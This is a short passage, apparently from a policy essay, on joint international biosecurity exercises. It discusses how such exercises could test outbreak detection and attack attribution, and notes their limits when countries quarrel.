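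Joint exercises would reveal how quickly each country notices an outbreak and where its hospitals run short. The organisers could limit what countries reveal by setting the exercise in a fictional country and starting with Track II experts, as Qi proposes. The most useful skill to practise might be working out who was responsible for an attack. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the ability to trace an attack as a deterrent in itself. Countries can also easily cancel exercises in a quarrel, as China apparently did with the naval exercise planned for 2011, so exercises cannot replace screening or safeguards that operate every day.
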